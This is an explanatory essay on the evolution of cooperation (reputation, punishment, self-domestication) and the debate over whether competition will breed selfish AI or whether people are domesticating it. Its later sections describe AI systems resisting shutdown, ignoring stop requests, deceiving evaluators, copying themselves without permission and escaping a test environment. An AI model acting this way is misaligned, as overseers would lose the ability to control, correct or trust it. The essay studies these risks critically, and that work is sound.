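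Being in a group complicates cooperation further because withholding help from one cheat also hurts the other members. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups of three in which each member could contribute to a common pot. Under the most robust rules, a member in good standing contributes if both others have good reputations and doesn't if exactly one has a bad one. Of the 12 situations to judge in this game, the successful rules agree on five, as the leading eight do. Each of the other seven can be judged good or bad, which gives 128 rules.

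Stopping at the first bad name keeps cheats from profiting while they are still rare, though it seems harsh on the third member. It can also backfire. Under 12 of the 128 rules, a population never recovered once too many people had lost their good names, because those people had too few chances to redeem themselves. Wei and colleagues assumed that everyone agreed about reputations, so their results don't show how well these rules would work if people formed their own opinions of each other.

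### Using reputation to choose a partner

A good reputation can benefit someone through indirect reciprocity or through reputation-based partner choice. Roberts and colleagues argued in *The benefits of being seen to help others* (2021) that researchers had confused the two. In indirect reciprocity, an observer gives up something to benefit the original helper, whereas in partner choice the observer picks the helper as a partner because the partnership is likely to benefit the observer.

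Donors who help strangers and people who choose long-term partners have different reasons to avoid cheats. A donor who meets a stranger once gives up 1 unit to help and gets nothing back from that stranger, so only the donor's own reputation gives it a reason to care who deserves help. Someone choosing a long-term partner gains from avoiding cheats even if no one is watching or would approve. Partner choice therefore doesn't need a shared rule about which refusals to help are justified.

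Indirect reciprocity can protect even someone nobody wants as a partner, provided that harming that person damages the offender's reputation.

### Paying to make cheats worse off

Punishment means giving something up to make someone who has cheated worse off. The best-known experiment, reported in Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), put 240 students in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 money units and could keep them or put some into a shared project. Each unit in the project paid 0.4 to every member of the group, so contributing a unit earned the group 1.6 but left the contributor 0.6 worse off.

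If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32. A student who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything got 44. In half the rounds, the students could then see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 from its target, so the three contributors could cancel the 12 gained by free-riding if they spent 4 units between them.

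Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that no two students met more than once. Punishers therefore could not benefit if their targets behaved better later, but 84 per cent of the students punished at least once. In about three quarters of cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. In the last round with punishment, 39 per cent of students contributed everything they had, while 59 per cent contributed nothing in the last round without it.

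The students' willingness to pay also makes the result hard to explain. Everyone who later meets a reformed free-rider benefits, whether or not they paid to punish him. A person who contributes but leaves the punishing to others ends up richer than one who does both, so selection should favour people who don't punish. If nobody punishes, free-riding returns. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

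Withholding help partly avoids the problem, because people who refuse to help keep the resources they would have given away. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free-rider problem* (2004), Panchanathan and Boyd modelled groups whose members first contribute to a common project and later help each other individually. Members who didn't contribute lost their claim to later help, and the others enforced contributions by withholding it. This sanction works only against people who need help.

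People may need to act together to stop a violent bully. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles modelled this in *Coordinated punishment of defectors sustains cooperation and can proliferate when rare* (2010). In their model, individuals first signal that they are willing to punish, and they go ahead only if enough others signal too. The more people join in, the less they lose in total by punishing a free-rider. Suppose that stopping a bully is worth 1 unit to each member of a group. A lone challenger might lose 12 units in the fight, for a net loss of 11. If six people together lose only 3 units, each loses half a unit and has a net gain of half a unit. While willing punishers are rare, they lose only a little by signalling, so the trait can spread even when few people start with it.

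These mechanisms can also harm people who don't deserve it. People can keep almost any rule in force, including a harmful one, if they punish everyone who breaks it and everyone who fails to punish rule-breakers, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in their 1992 article *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found that some people punish cooperators. For *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), they ran a similar contribution game in 16 cities, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, participants mostly punished those who contributed less than they did. In Athens, Muscat and several other cities, they also often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. This antisocial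 punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more accepting of things like tax evasion. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 18 out of 20 in Boston to less than 6 in Athens. The participants were mostly students, so the differences may not describe whole countries, but they show that the opportunity to punish can either support or undermine cooperation.

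### Did coalitions against bullies make humans milder?

If groups killed or expelled their most domineering members over many generations, they may have changed human nature as well as behaviour. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm gathered accounts of small-scale societies whose members kept would-be tyrants down with ridicule, disobedience, expulsion and sometimes killing. Richard Lee recorded a case among the !Kung of southern Africa in which a community ambushed a man named /Twi, who had killed three people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears, which spread the responsibility across the group.

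The primatologist Richard Wrangham builds on Boehm's work in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). He distinguishes reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. He argues that selection reduced reactive aggression because men who couldn't control their tempers were the most likely to be executed. Executioners had to plan the killings, so the same process would have left proactive aggression intact or even favoured it. Wrangham calls the result self-domestication.

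Even rare executions could have been enough to make a heritable tendency to violent outbursts uncommon. If half of a population carried the tendency and executions left these carriers with 5 per cent fewer children on average, they would make up only 0.6 per cent of the population after 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. This assumes that nothing favours the tendency, but violent men who fathered many children before anyone stopped them could have made up for the loss.

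A comparison with chimpanzees fits the hypothesis. In *Comparative rates of violence in chimpanzees and humans* (2006), Wrangham, Michael Wilson and Martin Muller estimated that non-lethal physical attacks within groups were hundreds of times more frequent among chimpanzees than among people in the small-scale society for which they had data. Violence between groups killed members of the two species at similar rates. Human skulls also changed in ways that resemble changes in domestic animals, with shorter faces, smaller brow ridges and smaller differences between men and women. In a Siberian experiment that began in 1959, researchers bred foxes for tameness alone, and some of the descendants developed floppy ears and patchy coats. Wrangham takes this as evidence that selection for a mild temperament can change the body as a by-product.

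Critics dispute that last step in particular. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the Siberian foxes descended from animals that Canadian fur farmers had bred for decades. Some of the supposed by-products were present before the experiment started. Diet, climate or chance could also have changed human faces.

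Even if humans did become milder, executions may not be the reason. The anthropologist Brian Hare, in *Survival of the Friendliest* (2017), puts more weight on the advantages of being friendly and self-controlled. Among bonobos, which are less violent than chimpanzees, alliances of females limit male aggression, and females may prefer gentler males as mates. Nobody can count the executions of 200,000 years ago, and recent foragers are an imperfect guide to ancient ones. The reports Boehm gathered show that small groups can control strong individuals this way, but how far this changed inherited temperament is much less certain.

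Wrangham acknowledges that the hypothesis also has an uncomfortable implication, because a coalition that can kill a bully can kill a dissenter just as easily. If such coalitions shaped human temperament, they favoured people who avoided offending the powerful majority, and those are only partly the same people who spare the weak.

### Good behaviour when nobody is watching

Reputation and punishment only affect behaviour that others find out about, so they might produce people who behave well in public and cheat in private. Ohtsuki and colleagues worked out when selection favours honesty in both settings. In their model, everyone hears about public acts, but others learn of a private act only with probability *q*. A "hypocrite" helps people with a good reputation in public and never helps in private.

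Suppose that *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and half of all encounters are public. Refusing to help in private saves 1 unit. If others find out, the offender loses 3 units per round until someone sees them help again. When a quarter of private acts come to light, regaining a good reputation takes 1.6 rounds on average, so the expected loss is 0.25 × 3 × 1.6 = 1.2 and helping in private is the better choice. When only a tenth come to light, the expected loss is about 0.55, so helping only in public is better. The two strategies do equally well when one in five private acts comes to light.

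If nine in ten encounters are public, the threshold rises to nearly one in three. Individuals can then repair a bad reputation faster, because they have more chances to be seen helping. This makes private honesty harder to maintain. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that their result can be read cynically, as showing that honest individuals help in private because doing so benefits them on average.

Selection could give individuals a conscience, meaning a disposition that works whether or not anyone is watching, so that they don't have to do this calculation themselves. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that such a disposition can leave a person better off than calculation. Someone whose guilt would spoil the gains from cheating can be trusted when no one is looking, and so gets opportunities that a person who cheats whenever it is safe does not, provided that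 others can recognise the disposition. Frank thought that emotions make it recognisable because signs such as blushing are hard to fake. He and his colleagues found that, after half an hour's conversation, students could predict better than chance who would cooperate in a single anonymous game.

Frank expected honest people and cheats to coexist. Suppose that checking a stranger's character always reveals the truth but lowers the checker's payoff by 0.25 units. An honest person who checks earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 from an honest partner. One who trusts everybody earns 3*h* − 1 on average, where *h* is the share of honest people. Once more than about 92 per cent are honest, trusting everybody earns more than checking, and cheats can spread again. If cheats learn to imitate the signs of honesty, their share grows.

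A generous disposition can also evolve without anyone reading faces. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (2011), Andrew Delton and colleagues argued that people can rarely be sure they won't meet a stranger again. If a lasting partnership is worth 20 units and giving uses up 1, giving is the better choice unless one is more than 95 per cent certain that this is the only meeting. Selection under these odds favours people who are generous by default, and they will stay generous in a laboratory even when the experimenter promises them anonymity. The students who paid to punish strangers in Fehr and Gächter's experiment may have been doing something similar. On this account the disposition is real, but it stays advantageous only while secret or one-off encounters are hard to recognise.

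Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher separated helping to build a reputation from helping to reward deserving recipients in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009). At any time, only half of their participants had a score that others could see. Participants helped much more when their own score was visible, but some still helped deserving recipients when it was not. Those who helped strategically earned more than those who did not.

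## The view that selection favours self-protecting AI without restraint toward people

Partner choice, reputation and punishment work because other people can withhold something a cheat wants or make the cheat worse off. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that people will gradually lose both of these powers over AI. He reasons that competition may make natural selection the main influence on what AI systems are like. Because natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, he concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

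He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its internal states. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A male that cared for every cub would leave fewer of his own. The killing can spread without any lion understanding this. Selfishness in this sense combines self-protection with a lack of restraint.

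### How competition could favour the less scrupulous system

Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, and another telling a similar agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so he expects it to do better in general.

How much better a less scrupulous agent does depends on enforcement. Suppose that a law-abiding agent earns 100 units per round, and that an illegal shortcut adds 10 but risks a fine of 100. The shortcut pays on average if the authorities catch fewer than one in ten uses of it. If they catch one in twenty, the less scrupulous agent averages 105. If owners spend what their agents earn on running more copies, less scrupulous agents can grow from 1 per cent of all agents to 57 per cent after 100 rounds. If the authorities catch 15 per cent, these agents average 95 and die out. This step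 therefore requires weak enforcement, but it can hold even while AI still depends on people.

The argument for self-protection is simpler. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so embedded in a company's daily work that removing it would cause chaos, Hendrycks expects the second to last longer and spread further. The system doesn't have to want anything for this to happen, and it may depend on its owners for electricity as much as they depend on it for services.

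He adds that one careful developer can't prevent this, because others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete the careful developer's.

### Trading with a party that has little to offer

Hendrycks then asks whether the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would protect people. Two of these are direct reciprocity, in which an individual helps another and gets help back later, and indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation. He thinks both might protect people while AI is about as capable as they are, but that far more capable AI would gain little from dealing with them, much as people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. Advanced AI systems could still be useful to each other, so reciprocity could develop among them and leave people out.

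For direct reciprocity, this conclusion depends entirely on AI no longer needing people, which greater ability alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose that in an hour an AI can translate 100 pages or check 20 invoices, while a person can translate 2 pages or check 1 invoice. Checking an invoice takes the AI as long as translating 5 pages, but takes the person only as long as translating 2. If the AI translates 3 pages for every invoice the person checks, both gain, even though the AI is better at both jobs. Economists call this comparative advantage, but it no longer protects the person if the AI can seize the office and its electricity and run another copy of itself there.

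Indirect reciprocity is different, because the victim doesn't need to have anything to offer. Someone who beats a dog can lose friends, although the dog could never have repaid them. An AI that harmed people could lose the cooperation of other AIs in the same way, if those AIs thought worse of it. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore also requires that AIs ignore how other AIs treat people when judging them. That is plausible, since selection would not obviously favour AIs that cared. But Boyd and Richerson argued that groups can enforce almost any rule, and this could include a rule against harming people, though establishing it would be harder than maintaining it.

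### Restraint that covers only other AIs

Kin selection spreads a trait that makes individuals help their relatives, because relatives often carry the same trait. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that this happens when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is what the recipient gains, *c* is what the helper loses, and relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random competitor to carry the helper's variant. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *r* must be above a third, so full siblings (*r* = ½) meet the condition and half-siblings (*r* = ¼) don't. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, though his conclusion fits the correct version. For an exact copy competing among many different systems, *r* is close to 1, so helping it gives the variant a net gain of about 3 − 1 = 2. For a person, *r* is 0, so helping gives the variant a net loss of 1.

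Hendrycks infers that kin selection would make AIs favour one another over people. He points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them the way people treat cows. The inference works for copies within a lineage, whether or not AI needs people, but it is much weaker for AI as a whole. Two lineages built by rival companies may share none of the variants that matter, in which case kin selection would not favour either one leaving the other's processors alone.

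Group selection can spread a trait that is bad for the individuals who have it if groups with more of those individuals outcompete other groups. Hendrycks expects it to make AIs cooperate more with each other and become more hostile to outsiders, like chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack outsiders. People would be outsiders unless they added value to the AIs' group.

This inference depends on AI no longer needing people. Suppose a mixed team of people and AIs produces 100 units and spends 30 on its human members, leaving 70. It outcompetes an AI-only team that produces 60 but loses to one that produces 80.

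Selection could also act on people and AI together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines parents' AI devices passing their algorithms to their children's devices. An algorithm that left its family with fewer children would then leave fewer copies of itself. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) likewise argues that growing interdependence could turn people and AI into a single unit of selection. Selection would protect families much less if algorithms could also spread by other routes, and companies now send the same model to millions of customers at once.

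If Hendrycks is right, AIs could evolve restraint toward one another and still show none toward people. Experiments in which AI agents learn to cooperate would then be poor evidence that the agents are safe for people, and agents that cooperate well might even be harder for people to resist.

Restraint among AIs isn't guaranteed either. In Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter programs that copied themselves faster appeared first, then parasites that needed other programs to reproduce, and then hyper-parasites. Later, some programs cooperated. Cheats then invaded the cooperators, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

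Favouring one's own kind doesn't reliably keep cheats out. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes simulated replicators that sometimes lost their copying code and became parasites. The parasites could get past defences that distinguish self from non-self because they kept other features of the replicators they came from. Tierra and these simulations used very simple programs, so they show that such cheating can evolve without much intelligence, but not how often advanced AI would cheat.

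### Incentives, consciences and coalitions

Some people hope that sufficiently intelligent AI will work out for itself that harming people is wrong, but Hendrycks argues that this depends on three claims: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that an AI that knows them will act on them. If each claim had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 34 per cent. An AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. This objection applies even to AI that still needs people.

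He finds three other mechanisms more promising: incentives, conscience and coalitions against dominant individuals. Reciprocity and kinship depend on people and AIs being useful or similar to each other, whereas developers can choose which behaviour training rewards and build checks into a system. None of the three is reliable on its own, so he wants to combine them.

Incentives can reward the wrong behaviour. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for pulling a child out of the Seine, and was later found to be pushing children in. Flexible agents may also behave well only when someone is watching. Hendrycks cites Boehm's observation that predatory people in small societies usually hide their tendencies and so pass them on.

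Researchers have built simple artificial consciences, separate modules that check an agent's possible actions and remove the unacceptable ones. Like Frank's guilt-prone people, an agent with a sound conscience would pass up gains it could safely take. But if passing them up makes it less competitive, selection will favour versions with a weaker conscience. Hendrycks also warns that an AI could deceive itself, much as people do, into believing that a harmful plan was harmless.

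Hendrycks's "AI Leviathan" would be a coalition of many AIs with different goals that stops any one AI from seizing control, like the coalitions against bullies that Boehm described. It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if the coalition turned on people. He therefore wants the coalition to keep depending on people, but concedes that people have little to offer advanced AI. In arguing against reciprocity, however, he expects some of the dependence this remedy needs to disappear.

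### How breeders could lose control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect selfish replication to lead reliably to cheating and manipulation in "ecosystem" scenarios, where people don't control reproduction. They think "breeder" scenarios, where they do, are less likely to end in catastrophe, but still see several ways for breeders to lose control.

Farmers have bred cows for milk, which doesn't help a cow escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape. Müller and colleagues, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describe this as "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry objects that greater ability doesn't bring a wish to escape.

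Developers also have to judge complex AI by how it behaves, so they can miss rare but serious failures. Suppose a system fails seriously once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure, but a million uses would produce about ten failures.

Control weakens further when many people do the selecting. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may prefer versions that hold users' attention, and attackers will prefer versions good at breaking into computers. Anyone can copy and change a model whose weights are public.

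Once AI systems reproduce without permission, attempts to remove them can make the problem worse. Suppose one in a thousand runaway copies is evasive, and each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. If the survivors multiply back to the original number each time, evasive copies make up about 5 per cent of the total after one clean-up, 71 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way.

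This argument applies even if AI still needs people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates its mammalian hosts. The virus can't reproduce without mammals, yet it often kills them, so dependence alone doesn't produce restraint. Restraint also requires that the host can refuse the parasite, or that the parasite does better when its host stays healthy.

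The Brighter Side of News reports that, in the April 2026 paper, Müller and colleagues said known AI agents could not yet fully replicate themselves and still relied on people for maintenance. By July, they were citing experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, or had exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They think these abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though they don't attribute the abilities themselves to evolution.

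### Why digital evolution could be faster

Software can copy itself in minutes, while a human generation takes decades. Digital inheritance could also preserve more of what each generation learns. Developers can store a learned skill in a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, or merge the weights of two models. Bacteria do something comparable when they pick up resistance genes from other lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a further step that Müller and colleagues foresee, in which a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then look for code that provides them instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

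AI systems can change faster without becoming better adapted. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. A system's fitness is the computing power it receives. Without further assumptions, average fitness can fall towards zero, because a successful system may design poor successors. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the systems can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of passing on a "locked" copy of itself, which keeps good designs from disappearing.

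People control the rewards throughout this model, but selection can still favour deception. Suppose evaluators give one AI 8 points for its real ability, while another gets 7 for ability and 2 more by misleading them. The second gets more computing power, and a system with 8 points for ability and 2 from deception would beat both. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement. That is harder to do for restraint than for mathematics, because a proof is easier to check than whether an agent passed up a chance to exploit someone. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, so it can't test whether they would join forces against people.

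### Keeping reproduction under human control

Müller and colleagues want people to control which AI systems reproduce and what they pass on. According to The Brighter Side of News, they propose that an AI should need human approval before it deploys itself or sets itself up on a server. Developers would record where adapters and merged models came from and review them, as breeders track pedigrees. Routine tests would make deceptive variants less likely to spread.

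The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete". This follows from the clean-up example, because a barrier that stops most copies favours those that can get past it. The Flemish academy KVAB, to which Steels belongs, makes the same demand in *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), but still considers evolution inside a closed test environment useful for finding solutions that people would miss.

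Regulators would need to know when a system has moved beyond such an environment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to apply without measurable limits. They propose that risk assessments should cover the whole system around a model, including its capacity to evolve, as well as whether the model itself is capable or deceptive.

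## The view that people are domesticating AI

Müller and colleagues want people to keep control over which AI systems reproduce, and Boudry and Friederich stress that people already have it. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, trained it and released it. GPT-5 was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed with other models in the wild. AI is therefore in roughly the position of dogs or wheat, and people can select for traits that would be ruinous in the wild.

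### The same conditions with opposite results

Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He first shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, which apply to selective breeding as well as to selection in the wild. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical of blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between breeding and blind selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Lewontin's conditions can be met either way, but the kind of selection can determine which trait spreads.

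Wild populations and populations controlled by a breeder can both meet Lewontin's conditions. Suppose half the dogs in a population are aggressive and pups take after their parents. In the wild, aggressive dogs get more food and raise six pups for every five that placid dogs raise, so they make up 55 per cent of the next generation. If a breeder stops nine in ten aggressive dogs from breeding, their share of the next generation falls to 11 per cent.

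Boudry and Friederich describe such differences using a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which places evolving populations along several dimensions, from textbook cases to marginal ones. Most wild animals are close to the textbook case because they inherit their traits from one or two parents, most genetic changes are small, and nobody directs the process. AI developers, by contrast, can replace a whole design at once. They also borrow ideas from rivals, which tangles the family tree of AI systems.

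Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection acts less strongly on lineages that mix. If a company can copy only the memory design of a successful system, any selfish tendency in that system doesn't spread with it. But mixing can also spread harmful traits, as it does when bacteria pick up resistance genes. Their argument therefore depends mostly on another dimension, whether someone with foresight does the selecting.

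### Docile toward whom?

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes how ruthlessly breeders select against aggression: people put down a dog that attacks someone, or at least don't let it breed. Boudry sees similar pressure on AI from companies, customers and regulators, who want it to be obedient and helpful. He thinks this has already made AI sycophantic and annoyingly cautious.

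Hendrycks expects competition to override such preferences. Boudry and Friederich counter with the example of aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, and an airline that neglects it can go out of business. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

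Market choice explains safety in aviation better than in nuclear power. Airline passengers choose their flight and are harmed if it crashes, so their choices favour safety. People who live near a reactor seldom chose it, and they depend on regulators. An AI agent that cheats its owner's competitors is more like the reactor, because the customer who picks the agent gains from the cheating and others are harmed. Customers would then select for agents that are docile toward them but unrestrained toward everyone else.

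Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". Breeders have selected some dogs to be vicious toward other animals or toward people other than their guardian. An army could control every copy of an AI weapon and still select the most lethal version.

In March 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen instead compared consumers to mates as sources of selection. This comparison fits the market better than dog breeding in one respect, because customers pick from what is on offer and don't control how AI systems reproduce. Mates can be very demanding, but they select for whatever appeals to them, which may have nothing to do with how a partner treats third parties.

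### What machine learning selects

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether selection could make AI systems selfish. In machine learning, he writes, selection operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that have to survive. Boudry quotes him with approval in *What Does AI Want?*. When a model scores badly in training, the training algorithm adjusts it instead of eliminating it, regardless of whether the change will help the model stay in use. Drexler also points out that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for one brief task. Such a product may contain no lasting individual for a survival instinct to protect.

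Boudry applies this to deception. When the pattern on a moth's wings fools a bird, the genes for that pattern leave more copies. He argues that nothing comparable happens when a language model misleads a user, because the model's spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. In his view, the model produces deceptive text because people wrote deceptive text, just as it writes declarations of undying love in the middle of a romance novel. He grants that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

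This argument is more convincing for a single conversation than for successive versions of a model. Suppose a chatbot that exaggerates how much work it has done keeps more subscribers, and its maker trains the next version on their ratings. Exaggeration then affects which behaviour is copied. But this kind of selection is slow, because a company adjusts a model thousands of times for each choice it makes between finished models. Drexler's point is therefore a good reason to doubt that competition between whole systems has already bred a survival instinct into AI. It leaves open whether the adjustments themselves produce self-protective behaviour, for example by rewarding agents that finish their jobs whatever gets in the way.

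### The 2026 exchange

After Müller and colleagues published their warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Boudry sent the journal a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thought they had overstated how close it was.

In the longer essay that the letter condenses, Boudry discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of Müller and colleagues' examples. This program keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the new version. They saw it as a step toward evolution without human control. Boudry replied that people chose the tests, such as fixing software bugs, so people still decided which agents had offspring. That is true, but here the breeder writes a rule once and a program applies it. Any trait that raises the test score can spread, whether or not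 the breeder wanted or noticed it.

Boudry answered the objection that many different people now select AI systems by saying that nobody ran a central breeding programme for dogs or medieval crops either. Thousands of breeders made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and produced many kinds of dog. He expects similar variety among AI systems to make it less likely that one selfish type takes over. This argument is stronger for traits that only some buyers want than for traits that suit nearly all of them. For example, a hospital, a trading firm and a spammer want very different things from an AI agent, but all three may prefer one that is hard to interrupt.

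Müller and colleagues replied in the journal on 2 July. They maintained that breeders can miss rare failures because breeders judge complex AI only by its "phenotype", or outward behaviour. They added that deception could come before evolution, because an AI that learned in training to deceive people could use its leverage over them to gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation.

They also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry responded that holding back a technology can also do serious damage. He attributes tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth to the ban on Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He is nonetheless open to regulating AI.

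He replied that dog breeders also saw only outward behaviour. For thousands of years they selected the dogs they liked without knowing about genes or embryos. Boudry and Friederich had already conceded in their article that AI might return engineering to this older way of working, in which people get what they want by trial and error without fully understanding why it works.

The history of dogs shows that breeders can produce docility without understanding its mechanism, but not that they can exclude rare failures. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders have sometimes ended up with poisonous plants because a dormant gene became active again. A dog that bites without warning is also only one dog, and its owner can put it down, but a hidden fault in a language model is present in every copy, and millions of people may be using those copies before anything triggers it.

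A dog cannot work out which traits its breeder wants and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI that understood its situation would probably subvert its own domestication. But they call this objection circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. This is a fair criticism of Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but an AI could have another motive to deceive, such as a goal that it could not reach if someone retrained it. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because natural selection would not be the cause, though they admit that this would be little comfort to the victims.

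In another response to the debate, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (2026), published in *Philosophy of Science*, rejects the focus on selfishness altogether. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, count it among the warnings that AI could evolve out of control. It makes sense to separate whether AI is selfish from whether it is dangerous, because a perfectly obedient AI weapon would be dangerous without being selfish. Evidence that people are breeding selfishness out of AI would therefore not be enough to show that the result is safe.

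### Where AI differs from livestock

Breeders could control animals strong enough to kill them, such as bulls and horses, because people could plan further ahead and build fences. AI developers are selecting for these same abilities in AI systems.

Boudry replies that developers have improved chess programs for decades, and that the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. However, chess programs can't act outside the game, whereas a coding agent that gets better at its job also gets better at finding its way around a computer's restrictions. Even if greater ability doesn't make an agent want to escape, it helps an agent that has some other reason to get past those restrictions.

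A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay raised a case of this kind. An agent system running on OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that people can lose control of an AI system that has not evolved in the wild, but it doesn't show that the system wanted to survive.

Breeders can also change a trait without meaning to, because traits are often linked. Suppose a company has 100 versions of an agent, and 20 of them ignore requests to stop. Those 20 finish 95 per cent of their jobs, while the rest finish 90 per cent because they stop when someone asks. If the company keeps the ten versions that finish the most jobs, all ten will ignore requests to stop. The company has then bred for self-protection even though it controls reproduction completely. It could avoid this by testing how each version responds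 to being stopped, but it would have to accept fewer finished jobs. Pilgrim and colleagues produced a similar side effect in a simulated market, where charging AI agents for the text they generated also made them far less accurate.

Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, whereas a dog breeder has to wait for the next litter. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson dislikes biological metaphors for AI for a related reason. She writes in *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025) that the power to engineer these systems gives people a different kind of responsibility from any they have toward true evolution. A company can't blame selection if it sells an agent that ignores requests to stop.

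### If AI goes feral

Domesticated animals go feral when they escape and choose their own mates. The equivalent for AI would be systems that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power or money. Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect many generations of such competition to produce systems that seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled jungle fight over a factory and the winners get to build their successors.

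They can't rule out that someone will deliberately set up such a contest, or mistakenly release AI systems that can copy themselves. Boudry has since written that some AI will plausibly go feral at some point, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Escaped AI would start out more like a feral dog than a wolf. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. How long this inherited docility lasts depends on how quickly generations pass. If 99 per cent of escaped AI copies are docile at first, but docile copies leave 5 per cent fewer successors than the others, only 37 per cent will be docile after 100 generations. That would take two centuries for dogs that breed every two years, but a little over three months for software that copies itself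 once a day.

Even then, Boudry doesn't expect the end of the world. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He notes as an exception that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would be in a weaker position than those humans because it would have to compete with docile AI that people could send after it. That defence works only if the docile systems are about as capable as the feral ones and stay docile. A parasite can also kill a great many individuals without wiping out the host species.

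Boudry and Friederich doubt that very intelligent AI would submit to blind evolution. They think it would more likely plan its own successors, much as people now plan new crops. Blind selection for selfishness would then no longer be the main concern. But the AI would choose the selection criteria, and people would have lost the control over its reproduction that was the reason to expect docility.

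## The view that it depends on whom people reward and how much AI needs them

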